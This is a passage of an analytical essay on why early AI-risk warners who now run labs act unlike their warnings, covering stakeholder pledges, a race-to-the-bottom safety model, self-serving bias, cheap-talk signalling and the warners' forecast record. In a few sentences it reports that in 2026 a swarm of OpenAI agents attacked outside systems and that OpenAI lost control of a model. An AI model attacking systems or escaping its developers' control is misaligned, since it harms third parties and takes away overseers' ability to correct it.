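On August 19, 2019, the chief executives of 181 large companies signed a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business group, promising to deliver value to employees, customers, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. Like the 2023 statement on extinction risk, it was short, prestigious and unenforceable. Its signatories already had power when they signed, so it is a better guide to what company leaders say in office than to what the early warners said before they gained power.

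Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 listed companies whose chief executives were signatories with similar companies whose chief executives were not. The signatories' companies had broken environmental and labor laws more often, emitted more carbon and spent more on lobbying. They also did not improve relative to the others after the signing. The researchers could follow the companies for only a few years, so they may have missed slower changes.

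Company documents provide similar evidence. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) looked for signs that companies had acted on the pledge. They checked the governance guidelines, bylaws and other papers of 136 American public companies, according to Fortune (2021). Among companies whose leaders sat on the Roundtable's board, 68 percent did not mention stakeholders in these documents at the end of 2020, Board Agenda (2021) reported. Bebchuk and Tallarita concluded that the statement was "mostly for show".

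Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached the opposite conclusion. They found that signatories had higher ratings for their treatment of workers, communities and the environment, and that some of these ratings kept improving. Signatories were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. They argue that signing was a costly signal, though a fuzzy one. Executives who sign and then act badly risk public shame, and insincere executives have more reason not to sign because they are more likely to act badly.

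Much of the disagreement comes from how each side measured conduct. Raghunandan and Rajgopal also found that signatories had better ratings, but they cite evidence that such ratings mostly reflect how much a company discloses. Fines for breaking the law are harder to influence with a well-written report. Their evidence is stronger on whether signatories treated workers and the environment better, but it can't account for the small difference over Russia.

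The same problem affects the AI scores. Warners' companies could score higher on a safety index based largely on what companies publish, even if their models are no safer. Nobody keeps a public record of AI accidents and broken safety rules as complete as the database of fines that Raghunandan and Rajgopal used, so researchers can't yet run the stricter test on AI companies.

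## Explanations for the gap between words and conduct

A leader who asked for regulation in 2015 and opposed it in 2024 may have been constrained by competitors, depended on investors, deceived himself, sincerely changed his mind, or been insincere from the start. These explanations predict different behavior, and the records of Altman, Hassabis, Amodei and Musk differ enough to test them. Commentators nevertheless often apply one explanation to every early warner.

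### A race that nobody wants to lose

People who make the race argument assume that someone will build dangerous AI whatever a careful developer does, and that it matters who gets there first. Anyone who believes this should build AI and be as careful as competition allows. They should also welcome rules that bind every rival, because being careful would then put them at less of a disadvantage.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled the competitive part of this argument in *Racing to the Precipice*, a year before Musk spoke at MIT. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, then chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*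 and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at *1 − e*, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and with an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the first case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*, and taking a win from a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds a risk of *ε* to the one in *n* races it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when *s = µ/(en)*. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team gains by changing its own choice alone. The chance of disaster is *1 − µ/(en)*, or zero if *µ* is at least *en*.

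If two teams with *µ* = 1 and an enmity of 1 were both perfectly safe, each would win half the time and nobody would cause a disaster, so each could expect a payoff of 0.5. But a team that cut its safety to 0.9 would win about 59.5 percent of the time and could expect about 0.54. Its rival has the same incentive, so both keep cutting until their safety is 0.5. They stop there because a further cut to 0.4 would lower a team's expected payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24. The chance of disaster is then 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is half what it would have been if both had stayed perfectly safe.

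The table applies the model's formulas to this race and three variations.

| Race | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

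Less enmity makes the race safer, and so does a higher *µ*, because a team then gains less by skimping on precautions. More teams usually make it more dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that knowledge of capabilities also increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble on low safety. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. With an enmity of 1, for example, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3. Frontier labs now release models and publish test scores every few weeks, so their race is much closer to this public one than to one in which teams know nothing about capabilities.

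Critics of the race argument object that each careful newcomer adds another competitor. The model supports this objection if the newcomer competes like the other teams. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, adding such a newcomer to a two-team race raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 67 percent. Armstrong and colleagues did not consider a newcomer that refuses to cut safety at all, but under their assumptions it would win fewer than 4 percent of races, the other two teams would cut their safety slightly further, and the chance of disaster would stay at almost exactly 50 percent.

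A newcomer could reply that the race was already crowded. In the model, a sixth team raises the chance of disaster only from 80 to 83 percent. Extra teams can even reduce the danger in the special case where teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than risk-taking, because a weak and desperate team is then less likely to win. A better reply is that a careful lab can influence its rivals' practices or the law, as Amodei claims Anthropic does. The model leaves out such influence, so it can't be used to test his claim.

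Under the same assumptions, a firm promise could be valuable. Suppose one of two teams binds itself to total safety and its rival believes it. The rival can get ahead with a much smaller cut in safety, and does best with a safety level of about 0.82. The chance of disaster falls from 50 percent to about 12 percent. Even the team that made the promise gains, with its expected payoff rising from 0.25 to 0.33. This is a good theoretical argument for a promise like the one Anthropic made in 2023 to pause training. But the argument holds only if rivals believe the promise, and Anthropic kept the power to rewrite its promise.

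These figures come from a single race with one winner and teams of equal promise, so they illustrate how competition works but don't estimate any real danger. They show that competition can make careful people careless, which fits much of the record. Altman made the race argument privately before OpenAI existed. Three frontier labs later wrote exceptions into their safety frameworks that apply if rivals are less careful.

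The race argument is much worse at explaining why OpenAI and Google objected to SB 1047, the California safety bill, which would have applied to their American competitors too. The two companies could answer that it would not have applied to Chinese competitors. But Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging teams to merge was the most useful way to reduce their number, and OpenAI dropped its similar promise to assist a leading rival without ever acting on it.

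### Dependence on other people's money and work

A chief executive may still believe their early warnings about AI but no longer have the power to act on them. Frontier labs need billions of dollars, computing power that other companies often own, and researchers who can easily find work at a rival. If investors, suppliers and employees can withdraw their support, a lab's leader can't go far against their wishes. If this explains the gap, we would expect labs to weaken their promises when they need money, and leaders to sometimes resist in private and lose.

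Hassabis fits this description best. He spent years trying to win DeepMind more independence from Google, failed, and stayed. OpenAI's board fits it too, since it had the legal authority to dismiss Altman in 2023 but gave way to the company's staff and Microsoft within five days. OpenAI also finished its conversion in October 2025 under deadlines its investors had set.

Outside pressure cannot be the main reason that xAI has the weakest safety record of the early warners' companies. Musk has much more control over his companies than Altman or Amodei has over theirs, so he should have been the freest of the three to act on his fears.

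Dependence on employees can also push a company towards caution. In 2018 Google let a Pentagon contract lapse after its staff protested. A lab that recruits people who fear AI risks losing them if it ignores that fear. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, it put a lot of revenue at risk, but if it had accepted them, it might have lost researchers who had joined because of its principles. The refusal is therefore compatible with the idea that dependence shapes a company's conduct, though dependence on investors alone would probably have favoured a deal.

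Even where this explanation fits, it excuses less than it seems to. Altman and Amodei chose to raise the money that now constrains them, and OpenAI's founders understood in 2017 how much they would need. A leader can also resign, as Sutskever and Coxon did, though that means giving up any influence over what the lab does next.

### Self-serving judgment

People often come to believe what suits them without noticing. The evidence about AI risk is ambiguous, so people with something at stake can easily read it in their own favor. If this explains the gap, the early warners are sincere, but we would expect their conclusions about which rules are workable or fair to keep matching their companies' interests, and each lab to think of itself as the responsible one.

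The best experiments on this use lawsuits as their scenario. In 1993 George Loewenstein, Linda Babcock and two colleagues gave 160 students the same material about a case in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000, and randomly assigned each one to play the plaintiff or the defendant. Before negotiating, the students predicted what a judge would award and said what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement.

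Chao, Robertson and Yokum (2018) report in *Crowd sourcing and data analytics* that, on average, plaintiffs predicted an award of $38,953 and defendants predicted $24,426. Plaintiffs thought $37,028 would be fair, and defendants thought $19,318. The students earned small rewards for accurate predictions, so they had a reason to say what they believed.

*Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes how the same researchers tested in 1995 when the bias arises. Some students learned their role before reading the case, and others learned it only after they had read the case, predicted the award and judged what was fair. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards. As they predicted, pairs who knew their roles from the start more often failed to settle.

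That result is less secure than the first. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their roles first. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis, which compared how well different hypotheses fit the data, favored the hypothesis of no effect. They still considered the replication successful.

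Altman published his proposals for regulation in February and March 2015, before he suggested an AI lab to Musk that May, and Amodei gave his early warnings when he had no company of his own. Both were closer to the students who read the case before learning their role, which is a reason to think their early judgments were less biased than their later ones, although they knew much less then about the systems they would build. This reasoning does not apply to Hassabis and Legg, who had already founded DeepMind.

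Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tested a way to reduce this bias. They gave the motorcycle case to 49 pairs of business students, whose results counted towards their grades. In 23 of the pairs, each student first had to list the weaknesses in their own case.

| Result | Ordinary pairs | Pairs who listed their weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to settle in 30 minutes | 35% | 4% |
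| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |
| Average gap between the two sides' predictions | $21,783 | $4,676 |

Simply telling people about the bias had not worked in the researchers' earlier tests. People who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Professionals can be overconfident too. Chao and colleagues describe a survey that asked 481 American litigators to name the minimum outcome they would consider a win in a pending case and to estimate their chance of achieving it. The median estimate was 70 percent, but only 56 percent of the lawyers achieved their minimum. Because lawyers choose their cases, this is weaker evidence than a study that assigned cases at random would provide.

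Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested with 468 law students whether listing the weaknesses of their own case reduced bias. It made their predictions less biased, but didn't correct their views of what was fair. Stark and Milyavsky also review an experiment in which a €100 reward for accuracy failed to remove the bias, and a study that could not reproduce the benefit of listing weaknesses with practicing lawyers. The researchers in that study suggested that people may resist the technique more when they have a real case to win.

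The argument over AI regulation is mostly about what is fair and proportionate, the kind of judgment that proved hardest to correct. The students could open an envelope to see the right answer, but nobody will ever be able to do that for AI regulation. Lab leaders also have far more at stake than a course grade.

Several facts in the record look like effects of this bias. OpenAI's founders feared that Hassabis wanted to be a dictator, while each group thought of itself as the careful one. Two months after Anthropic began renting his chips, Musk decided he had been wrong about the company. Bengio, who had no lab to protect, has admitted he believed what he needed to believe. Amodei's 2026 support for stricter testing fits less well, because it could hurt Anthropic considerably, but a bias can influence someone's judgment without deciding every question.

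Bias is hard to prove, so the most useful evidence comes from people with different stakes who judged the same facts. In one such comparison, Cotra, who works for the evaluator METR, thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated research, while the company said only that it might soon do so. Her judgment was less convenient for Anthropic, as the bias theory predicts, but people who are worried about AI may also be more likely to work at METR.

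A blunter theory is that power itself makes people hypocrites. "Power Increases Hypocrisy", published in Psychological Science in 2010, reports five experiments with that conclusion. In one, Dutch students who had just recalled a time when they were powerful condemned cheating on expenses more strongly than other participants did, yet reported suspiciously high dice rolls when those earned them lottery tickets.

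Diederik Stapel, one of the 2010 paper's three authors, fabricated data in other work, but the journal's notice *Retraction of “The Secret Life of Emotions”* records that investigators found no evidence of fraud in the 2010 paper. Its method is still in doubt. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) acknowledged that other researchers had questioned whether recalling an experience of power has reliable effects. In the first two of three preregistered studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* (Imada, Hopthrow and Zibell), the usual techniques did not make people feel more powerful. FORRT's *Moral Hypocrisy* lists a failed replication of a related finding. The 2010 experiments are therefore too weak to explain anything about the leaders of AI companies.

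### An honest change of view

The systems that labs built differed from the ones people imagined in 2015. Altman had described a program that pursues a goal single-mindedly and uses up the resources people need. Language models learn from human writing, take instructions in ordinary words and usually do roughly what users ask. Someone who watched them improve until 2023 could reasonably have become less afraid.

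If the early warners changed their minds honestly, they should have given reasons at the time, based on evidence other people can check. They should also have become more worried at some points and less at others, since some of the news about AI was bad.

Amodei comes closest to this standard. He justified both his 2023 rejection of a pause and his 2026 call for mandatory testing by citing what models could do at the time. His views moved towards rules that would cost his company more, so convenience doesn't easily explain the change.

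Altman's stated reasons are less complete. Months after he signed the statement on extinction risk, and shortly before the board dismissed him in November 2023, he said in an interview, "I actually don’t think we’re all going to go extinct," and predicted "the best world ever". His essay "The Intelligence Age", published in September 2024, did not mention extinction, and the only drawback it specified was disruption to jobs.

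A person can think extinction unlikely and still want governments to prevent it, so these statements don't flatly contradict each other. But his essay about where AI was heading didn't explain what had become of the danger he described in 2015, though it was a natural place to do so. He could better explain his position on regulation, because he could point to America's small lead over China.

In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out an attack that was much like the unpredictable behavior Altman had warned about in 2015. If his fears had really eased because chatbots were obedient, such incidents should have revived them. By that autumn he was asking for limits and delays, which fits this explanation, though he had other reasons to ask, since his company had just lost control of a model.

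Honest learning is a less convincing explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause. The company's stated reasons may be good, but they have little to do with discovering that AI was safer than it had seemed.

### Warnings as marketing

Many critics think the warnings were never really about safety. One accusation is that talk of extinction advertises the product, because a machine that could end the world must be powerful and valuable. Another is that such talk helps companies influence regulation, either by distracting lawmakers from present harms or by producing rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

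Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes the strongest argument about distraction. He starts with a meeting of American cigarette executives in New York in December 1953. They decided to ask for more research rather than deny outright that smoking was harmful, and other industries copied them. He argues that AI is the first industry to draw attention to enormous future harms rather than dispute the evidence of present harm. Even nuclear power companies played down the risk of catastrophe.

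Kayser-Bril's main evidence is timing. In early 2023 European politicians were negotiating the AI Act and discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. A letter in March then asked for a pause, which the executives who signed it did not observe, and a statement in May warned of extinction. In September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement's words and moments later praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she later pushed to weaken much of the AI Act. He doubts that the executives planned this together and thinks it more likely that each saw how well the story worked.

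The theory predicts some later events well. If talk of future catastrophe was only a distraction, companies should have resisted as soon as someone wrote a bill to address it, and OpenAI and Google did oppose SB 1047. OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels for a lighter AI Act also fits. But Kayser-Bril infers motives from results and cites no document in which an executive describes a plan to distract. Politicians may have repeated the extinction statement because hundreds of scientists who did not run AI companies had also signed it.

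The main problem with the marketing theory is that the fears are older than the products. Amodei raised the danger AI could pose to nuclear deterrence in 2015, when he was advising a charity evaluator and had nothing to sell. Sutskever worried about unsafe AI in a private email in January 2016, almost seven years before ChatGPT. Legg named AI as his top risk for the century in 2011, but his case is less clear because DeepMind was already looking for investors and one of its early backers, Tallinn, cared about this risk. Altman's private emails have the same weakness, since he wrote them to a wealthy man whose funding he wanted.

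The behavior of other executives is also hard to square with the theory. If frightening the public were good for business, the richest technology companies should have been doing it. Most of their leaders did the opposite:

- Mark Zuckerberg said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid.
- Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018.
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast".
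- Jensen Huang of Nvidia, whose company has perhaps gained more from AI than any other, told The New Yorker that year that he had never worried about the technology.

These objections don't rule out a subtler version of the theory, in which a young lab uses fear to attract idealistic researchers and donors, then speaks more cheerfully once it needs ordinary investors and has regulators to calm. Altman's record fits this pattern. He described the danger vividly in 2015, when he was recruiting Musk, and was talking about the best world ever by late 2023. Brockman wrote in 2018 that the moral high ground was OpenAI's biggest tool. Yet Altman also asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, when OpenAI already had a hugely successful product and Microsoft's money, so his change in tone wasn't steady.

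Critics who suspect a plan to influence regulation need to specify the plan, because different plans would lead a company to take different positions. A company that wants costly rules to drive out small rivals would be expected to support strict laws, while one that wants to distract lawmakers would be expected to oppose them. OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is consistent with the second plan and contradicts the first. Anthropic's support for mandatory testing could fit the first, although the framework it published in June 2026 exempts small companies. Neither theory explains both labs' positions, and critics who switch between the two can make any position look cynical.

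What survives of the marketing theory is that companies found the danger useful. The evidence that they invented it is poor.

### Explanations that work together

Most of these explanations are compatible, and some strengthen each other. A race makes AI more expensive to build, which makes a lab more dependent on investors. Both pressures give the lab's leader a reason to believe that his company is the careful one and that strict rules would only help somebody worse. The race argument may be true, but a self-serving person would want to believe it, so a leader's confidence in it is weak evidence for it.

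Only the strongest version of the marketing theory, in which the leaders never believed in the danger, rules out the other explanations. A mixture of competition, dependence and self-serving judgment fits Altman and Hassabis reasonably well. Honest changes of view better explain Amodei's public positions, while competition seems to better explain his company's retreat from its promise to pause. Self-serving judgment explains more of Musk's conduct than dependence does, and some of xAI's failures may be due to carelessness alone.

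A leader would give much the same speech under any of these explanations, so speeches can't show which of them apply. The most useful evidence would be the risk estimates that people inside a lab wrote down at the time, compared with the company's decisions and test results.

| Pattern in a lab's private estimates | Explanation it would favor |
|---|---|
| They stay high, and the lab loosens its rules when a rival catches up | The race argument |
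| They stay high, and the lab loosens its rules when it needs money | Dependence |
| They fall as the company's stake grows, without new test results | Self-serving judgment |
| They rise and fall with test results | An honest change of view |
| They were low all along, while the public warnings were dire | Marketing |

The emails from Musk's lawsuit show only a little of this, because they are mostly about money and control and most date from before 2019. Later lawsuits or departing employees may reveal more.

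A lab gaining a clear lead would also be a good test, because its leader could no longer say that a rival was forcing him to hurry. A leader who had made the race argument sincerely should then slow down, while one who mainly needed revenue would be tempted to use the lead to win customers. One of Anthropic's two remaining firm promises to delay applies if it gains such a lead in automating AI research. If Anthropic gains that lead, Amodei will have to keep the promise or give a reason other than the race for continuing.

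## How much weight the warnings deserve

Even if new documents proved that Altman never believed his 2015 blog posts, AI might still be as dangerous as he said, because his motives don't affect how the machines behave. Someone who hears an alarming claim about AI has to decide whether the speaker means it, whether the speaker knows enough to judge, and whether the danger is real. People who argue about hypocrisy often treat evidence on one of these questions as if it settled the others, though a sincere speaker may know too little to judge the danger.

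### Hypocrisy and truth

Rejecting advice because the adviser doesn't follow it is a fallacy known as *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of a neighbor who recommends regular exercise but gets none. Her advice may still be good. Rejecting a claim only because it suits the speaker's interests is also a mistake. Critics make these mistakes when they dismiss the danger of AI because Musk builds it, or because talk of danger helps Anthropic recruit.

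Altman argued in 2015 that a capable program could use up resources people need while pursuing a harmless goal. Anyone can examine that argument without knowing anything about Altman. But sometimes a speaker makes a statement without offering an argument. *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* points out that casting doubt on the speaker's credibility is then a response to the statement and not to an argument. This can be reasonable, because the listener has only the speaker's word to go on.

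*Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) explains when a charge of hypocrisy is relevant. If a father who smokes tells his son not to, his smoking doesn't make cigarettes healthy, but it may suggest that he is insincere, and people have little reason to defer to an insincere authority. For the charge to hold, the father must break his own rule regularly, in similar circumstances, and at about the time he gives the advice. A father who sends a small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up himself is not a hypocrite, because adults need less sleep.

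By these standards, Musk is more open to the charge of inconsistency than Altman. He registered xAI less than two weeks before the date of the letter asking for a pause. Altman called for a new agency nine years before OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which is long enough for an honest change of mind. But he also asked the Senate for a licensing agency only 15 months before that opposition, so the charge still partly applies to him.

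Aikin notes that hypocrisy can also be evidence that a proposal is impractical. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause suggests that voluntary pauses are hard to keep when rivals don't pause. If anything, this supports the warnings about a race, much as a father's failure to quit smoking is some evidence that cigarettes are addictive. It gives no reason to think AI is safe.

A lab leader's conduct is weak evidence about the danger itself. If he acts as though the risk is small, he may believe it is small, and if he is well informed, his belief is some evidence that it is. But under the race argument, even someone who fears AI has a reason to build it, so building it reveals little about his beliefs.

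### When the audience has only the speaker's word

*Musk on AGI Timeframes* preserves a comment that Musk posted on the website Edge in November 2014. He wrote that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" could not know how fast AI was improving, and added that he was not crying wolf about something he didn't understand. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* reported that the comment later disappeared from the site. Readers could not check what Musk had seen at DeepMind, so the weight his warning deserved depended heavily on his sincerity and judgment.

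*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much a listener can learn in this position. A well-informed speaker makes a statement to a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The statement is "cheap talk", meaning that making it brings the speaker no direct penalty or reward. In the model, the speaker reveals only a rough range within which the truth lies, and the statement can be more informative when the two people want more similar things.

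Suppose a danger is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, and an official wants precautions that match it exactly. A lab leader knows the true value but wants precautions 0.1 weaker. If the official believed any number the leader gave, a leader who knew the danger was 0.6 would report 0.5. The official therefore can't simply believe precise numbers.

This leader can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 0.7. The official responds by setting precautions at the middle of the range he names, which is 0.85 if he says "above" and 0.35 if he says "below". A leader who knows the danger is exactly 0.7 would like precautions of 0.6, which is equally far from both, so he gains nothing by lying. A leader who knows the danger is higher or lower than 0.7 does better by telling the truth. If the precautions the leader and the official want differ by 0.25 or more, the leader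 can't credibly convey anything.

Another speaker might want precautions 0.1 *stronger* than the official does, perhaps because alarm brings in donations. His line between reassurance and alarm falls at 0.3, so his alarm moves the official only from 0.5 to 0.65, while the same alarm from the leader who dislikes regulation moves the official to 0.85. A warning deserves more weight when it is inconvenient for the person who gives it. This is hard to apply to lab leaders because observers disagree about whether their interests favor stronger or weaker precautions.

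The worst case for the listener is a speaker who wants the same response whatever the truth is. In the simplest version of that case, which Wolitzky describes in *Cheap Talk* (2024), the speaker's words carry no information.

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that actions can convey information that words can't. In its example, employers can't tell workers who are worth 1 to them from workers who are worth 2. Each unit of schooling costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, and it makes nobody more productive. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he skips it. A more productive worker gets the schooling because he spends only 0.75 for the same gain, and employers can then tell the two apart. If employers required only 0.8 units, everyone would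 get them and employers would learn nothing.

A sacrifice is therefore a signal only if an insincere person would lose more by making it than he would gain. Signing a one-sentence statement about extinction is like the 0.8 units of schooling, because almost anyone can do it at little loss. Delaying a large training run is closer to the 1.5 units, because a worried and an unworried leader lose the same revenue, but the worried one gets some safety in return. It also matters which belief an act reveals. Anthropic lost a great deal by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but the refusal revealed a belief about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it is only indirect evidence of what Amodei thinks about extinction.

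CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University, classifies costly signals by when the sender bears the cost. A company ties its hands when it publicly promises to test its models, because backing down would damage its reputation. Money spent on testing facilities is a sunk cost, while agreeing to years of outside verification creates installment costs, which the company bears over time. Anthropic tied its hands with its 2023 promise to pause, but it could release itself by rewriting its own policy and accepting the criticism. Installment costs suit AI better because they continue after public attention has moved elsewhere.

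### How far a warning should move a forecaster

Bayes' rule expresses these ideas in numbers. A forecaster starts with the odds that a danger is serious. She multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing the evidence if the danger is serious divided by the chance of seeing it if it isn't. The forecaster in the table starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9. The other figures are invented for illustration.

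| What she sees | Chance of seeing it if the danger is serious | Chance if it isn't | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning the speaker would give anyway | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| A free warning the speaker would be less likely to give if AI were safe | 80% | 40% | 18% |
| An expensive delay with no other obvious motive | 40% | 5% | 47% |
| The same delay by a company with other reasons for it | 40% | 20% | 18% |
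| Four independent free warnings | 41% | 3% | 64% |
| Four free warnings from people who may share a motive | 56% | 27% | 19% |

A warning that a speaker would give whether or not they were worried is no evidence of worry, however sincere it sounds. An expensive delay is strong evidence, but only because an unworried company would rarely choose it. If the company has other reasons to delay, the delay is much weaker evidence. OpenAI's decision not to sell shares in 2026 is such a case.

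In the last row, she thinks there is a one in four chance that a shared motive would make all four people speak up whether or not the danger is serious. Otherwise each decides separately, as in the second row. The chance of hearing all four is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8⁴ if the danger is serious and 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4⁴ if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is about 2, compared with 16 for four independent warnings. The ratio could never exceed 4, and her estimate could never exceed 31 percent, no matter how many more people joined in, because there would always be at least a one in four chance that everyone would give the warning even if the danger weren't serious.

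Shared information has a similar effect even when everyone is honest. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that dependent sources are only as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, often very few. When the errors of *n* equally accurate sources all have a correlation of *ρ* with one another, the sources are equivalent to *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, four sources are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a thousand to no more than 1.25.

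The early warners relied heavily on one another, so their warnings should not be counted as five independent judgments. Altman thanked Amodei for reading drafts of his posts, and Musk based his claim to special knowledge on what he had seen at Hassabis and Legg's company. Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom before they founded a lab together, which Amodei later joined. On September 12, 2026, three lab leaders endorsed a fourth leader's essay within hours, and those four should not be counted as independent either.

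The 47 percent in the table also assumes that the speaker is a good judge of the danger. Suppose a delay proved that a lab leader was sincere, but people in his position come to believe in a serious danger 80 percent of the time when it exists and 40 percent of the time when it doesn't. The forecaster should still put the probability of serious danger at only 18 percent, because people in his position often sincerely believe in a danger that doesn't exist.

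### How the warners' own forecasts turned out

Some of the warners made predictions precise enough to check against what happened. In his Edge comment, Musk put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or ten at most. In 2015 Altman thought superhuman machine intelligence was "probably still decades away". Sutskever gave few public warnings in those years, but the most detailed forecasts are in two emails he sent Musk in June and July 2017, which OpenAI published. Brockman made a forecast about safety in January 2018.

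| Forecast | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk: risk of something seriously dangerous in 5 to 10 years | November 2024 | No disaster of the kind he described | Too early |
| Altman: superhuman AI decades away | 2035 or later | AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 but still failed at most freelance projects | Open, but may prove too late |
| Sutskever: a robot hand learns one of three tricks, such as solving a Rubik's cube | December 2017 | OpenAI's hand solved the cube in October 2019 | Almost two years late |
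| Sutskever: OpenAI completely solves adversarial examples | August 2017 | Still unsolved | Wrong |
| Sutskever: robotics completely solved | July 2020 | Robots still can't do most manual work | Wrong |
| Sutskever: AI solves a long-standing unproven theorem | July 2020 | Became common in 2026 | Years late |
| Sutskever: AI consistently wins programming contests | July 2020 | An OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the university world finals in September 2025 | About five years late |
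| Sutskever: convincing chatbots that can't pass the Turing test | July 2020 | OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 | Roughly right |
| Sutskever: hardware gets 10 times faster each year for 4 to 5 years | 2021 to 2022 | Leading chips got about 8 times faster in 5 years | Far too high |
| Sutskever: AGI needs under $10 billion of hardware | No date | Labs spend much more and have not clearly built it | Probably too low |
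| Brockman: OpenAI on course to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" | January 2021 | OpenAI lost control of a model in 2026 | Wrong |

Musk's forecast is the hardest to score fairly because he gave no probability, and a risk can be real for ten years without anything happening. The swarm of OpenAI agents attacked outside systems in 2026, less than two years after his deadline. The attack somewhat resembled what he feared, but nobody was hurt.

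In a December 2018 email, Musk put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google, without a dramatic change in its execution and resources, at "0%. Not 1%." He said OpenAI needed billions of dollars a year, and it went on to raise them, so the forecast was less foolish than it now looks.

Sutskever's theorem and contest predictions came true, but late. For example, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026 (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, 2026). He was also right that computing power would matter enormously, but his hardware forecast implied a speed-up of 10,000 to 100,000 times. Nvidia's leading chip could do about 125 trillion of the relevant operations a second in 2017 and about a thousand trillion in 2022, roughly an eightfold increase. Labs made up part of the difference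 by buying far more chips, which helps explain why $10 billion now looks low. At the rate Anthropic agreed to pay for Colossus 1, that sum would rent a single data center for eight months.

He expected the right algorithm to emerge from competition between simulated agents, perhaps by 2023 to 2025. The systems that came closest to AGI instead learned mainly from human writing. He was therefore more accurate about roughly when AI would become powerful than about how, and knowing how matters more for making it safe.

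The worst predictions were about safety. In July 2017 Sutskever expected to solve adversarial examples completely within about seven weeks. These are inputs, such as slightly altered photographs, that trick an AI system into a mistake. Six months later Brockman thought OpenAI was uniquely placed to solve safety in three years. Both were more confident about removing dangers than the results justified, which is a reason to be wary when a lab leader describes a risk as serious but manageable by his own company.

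These emails are also weak evidence of what the two men privately believed, because the prospect of cheap AGI only a few years away would appeal to a donor.

Altman's reasoning has held up better than his timeline. In a footnote, he suggested comparing computers with a brain that has 100 trillion synapses and whose average neuron fires five times a second. That makes 500 trillion events a second. On the generous assumption that simulating one event takes one operation, a single leading chip had passed that speed by 2022. He also named learning without labeled examples as the weak point to watch, and progress there made language models possible. Readers who followed his reasoning would have noticed the change sooner than those who remembered only his timeline of "decades".

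This small and uneven sample suggests that the early warners were often right about the direction of progress, poor at predicting its timing, and too hopeful about safety. None of the forecasts gave a probability of catastrophe, so their record can't show whether their central warning is correct.

### Assessments from outside the companies

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, the public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments, about the pace of AI. Assuming that AI will outperform the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at some point this century, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

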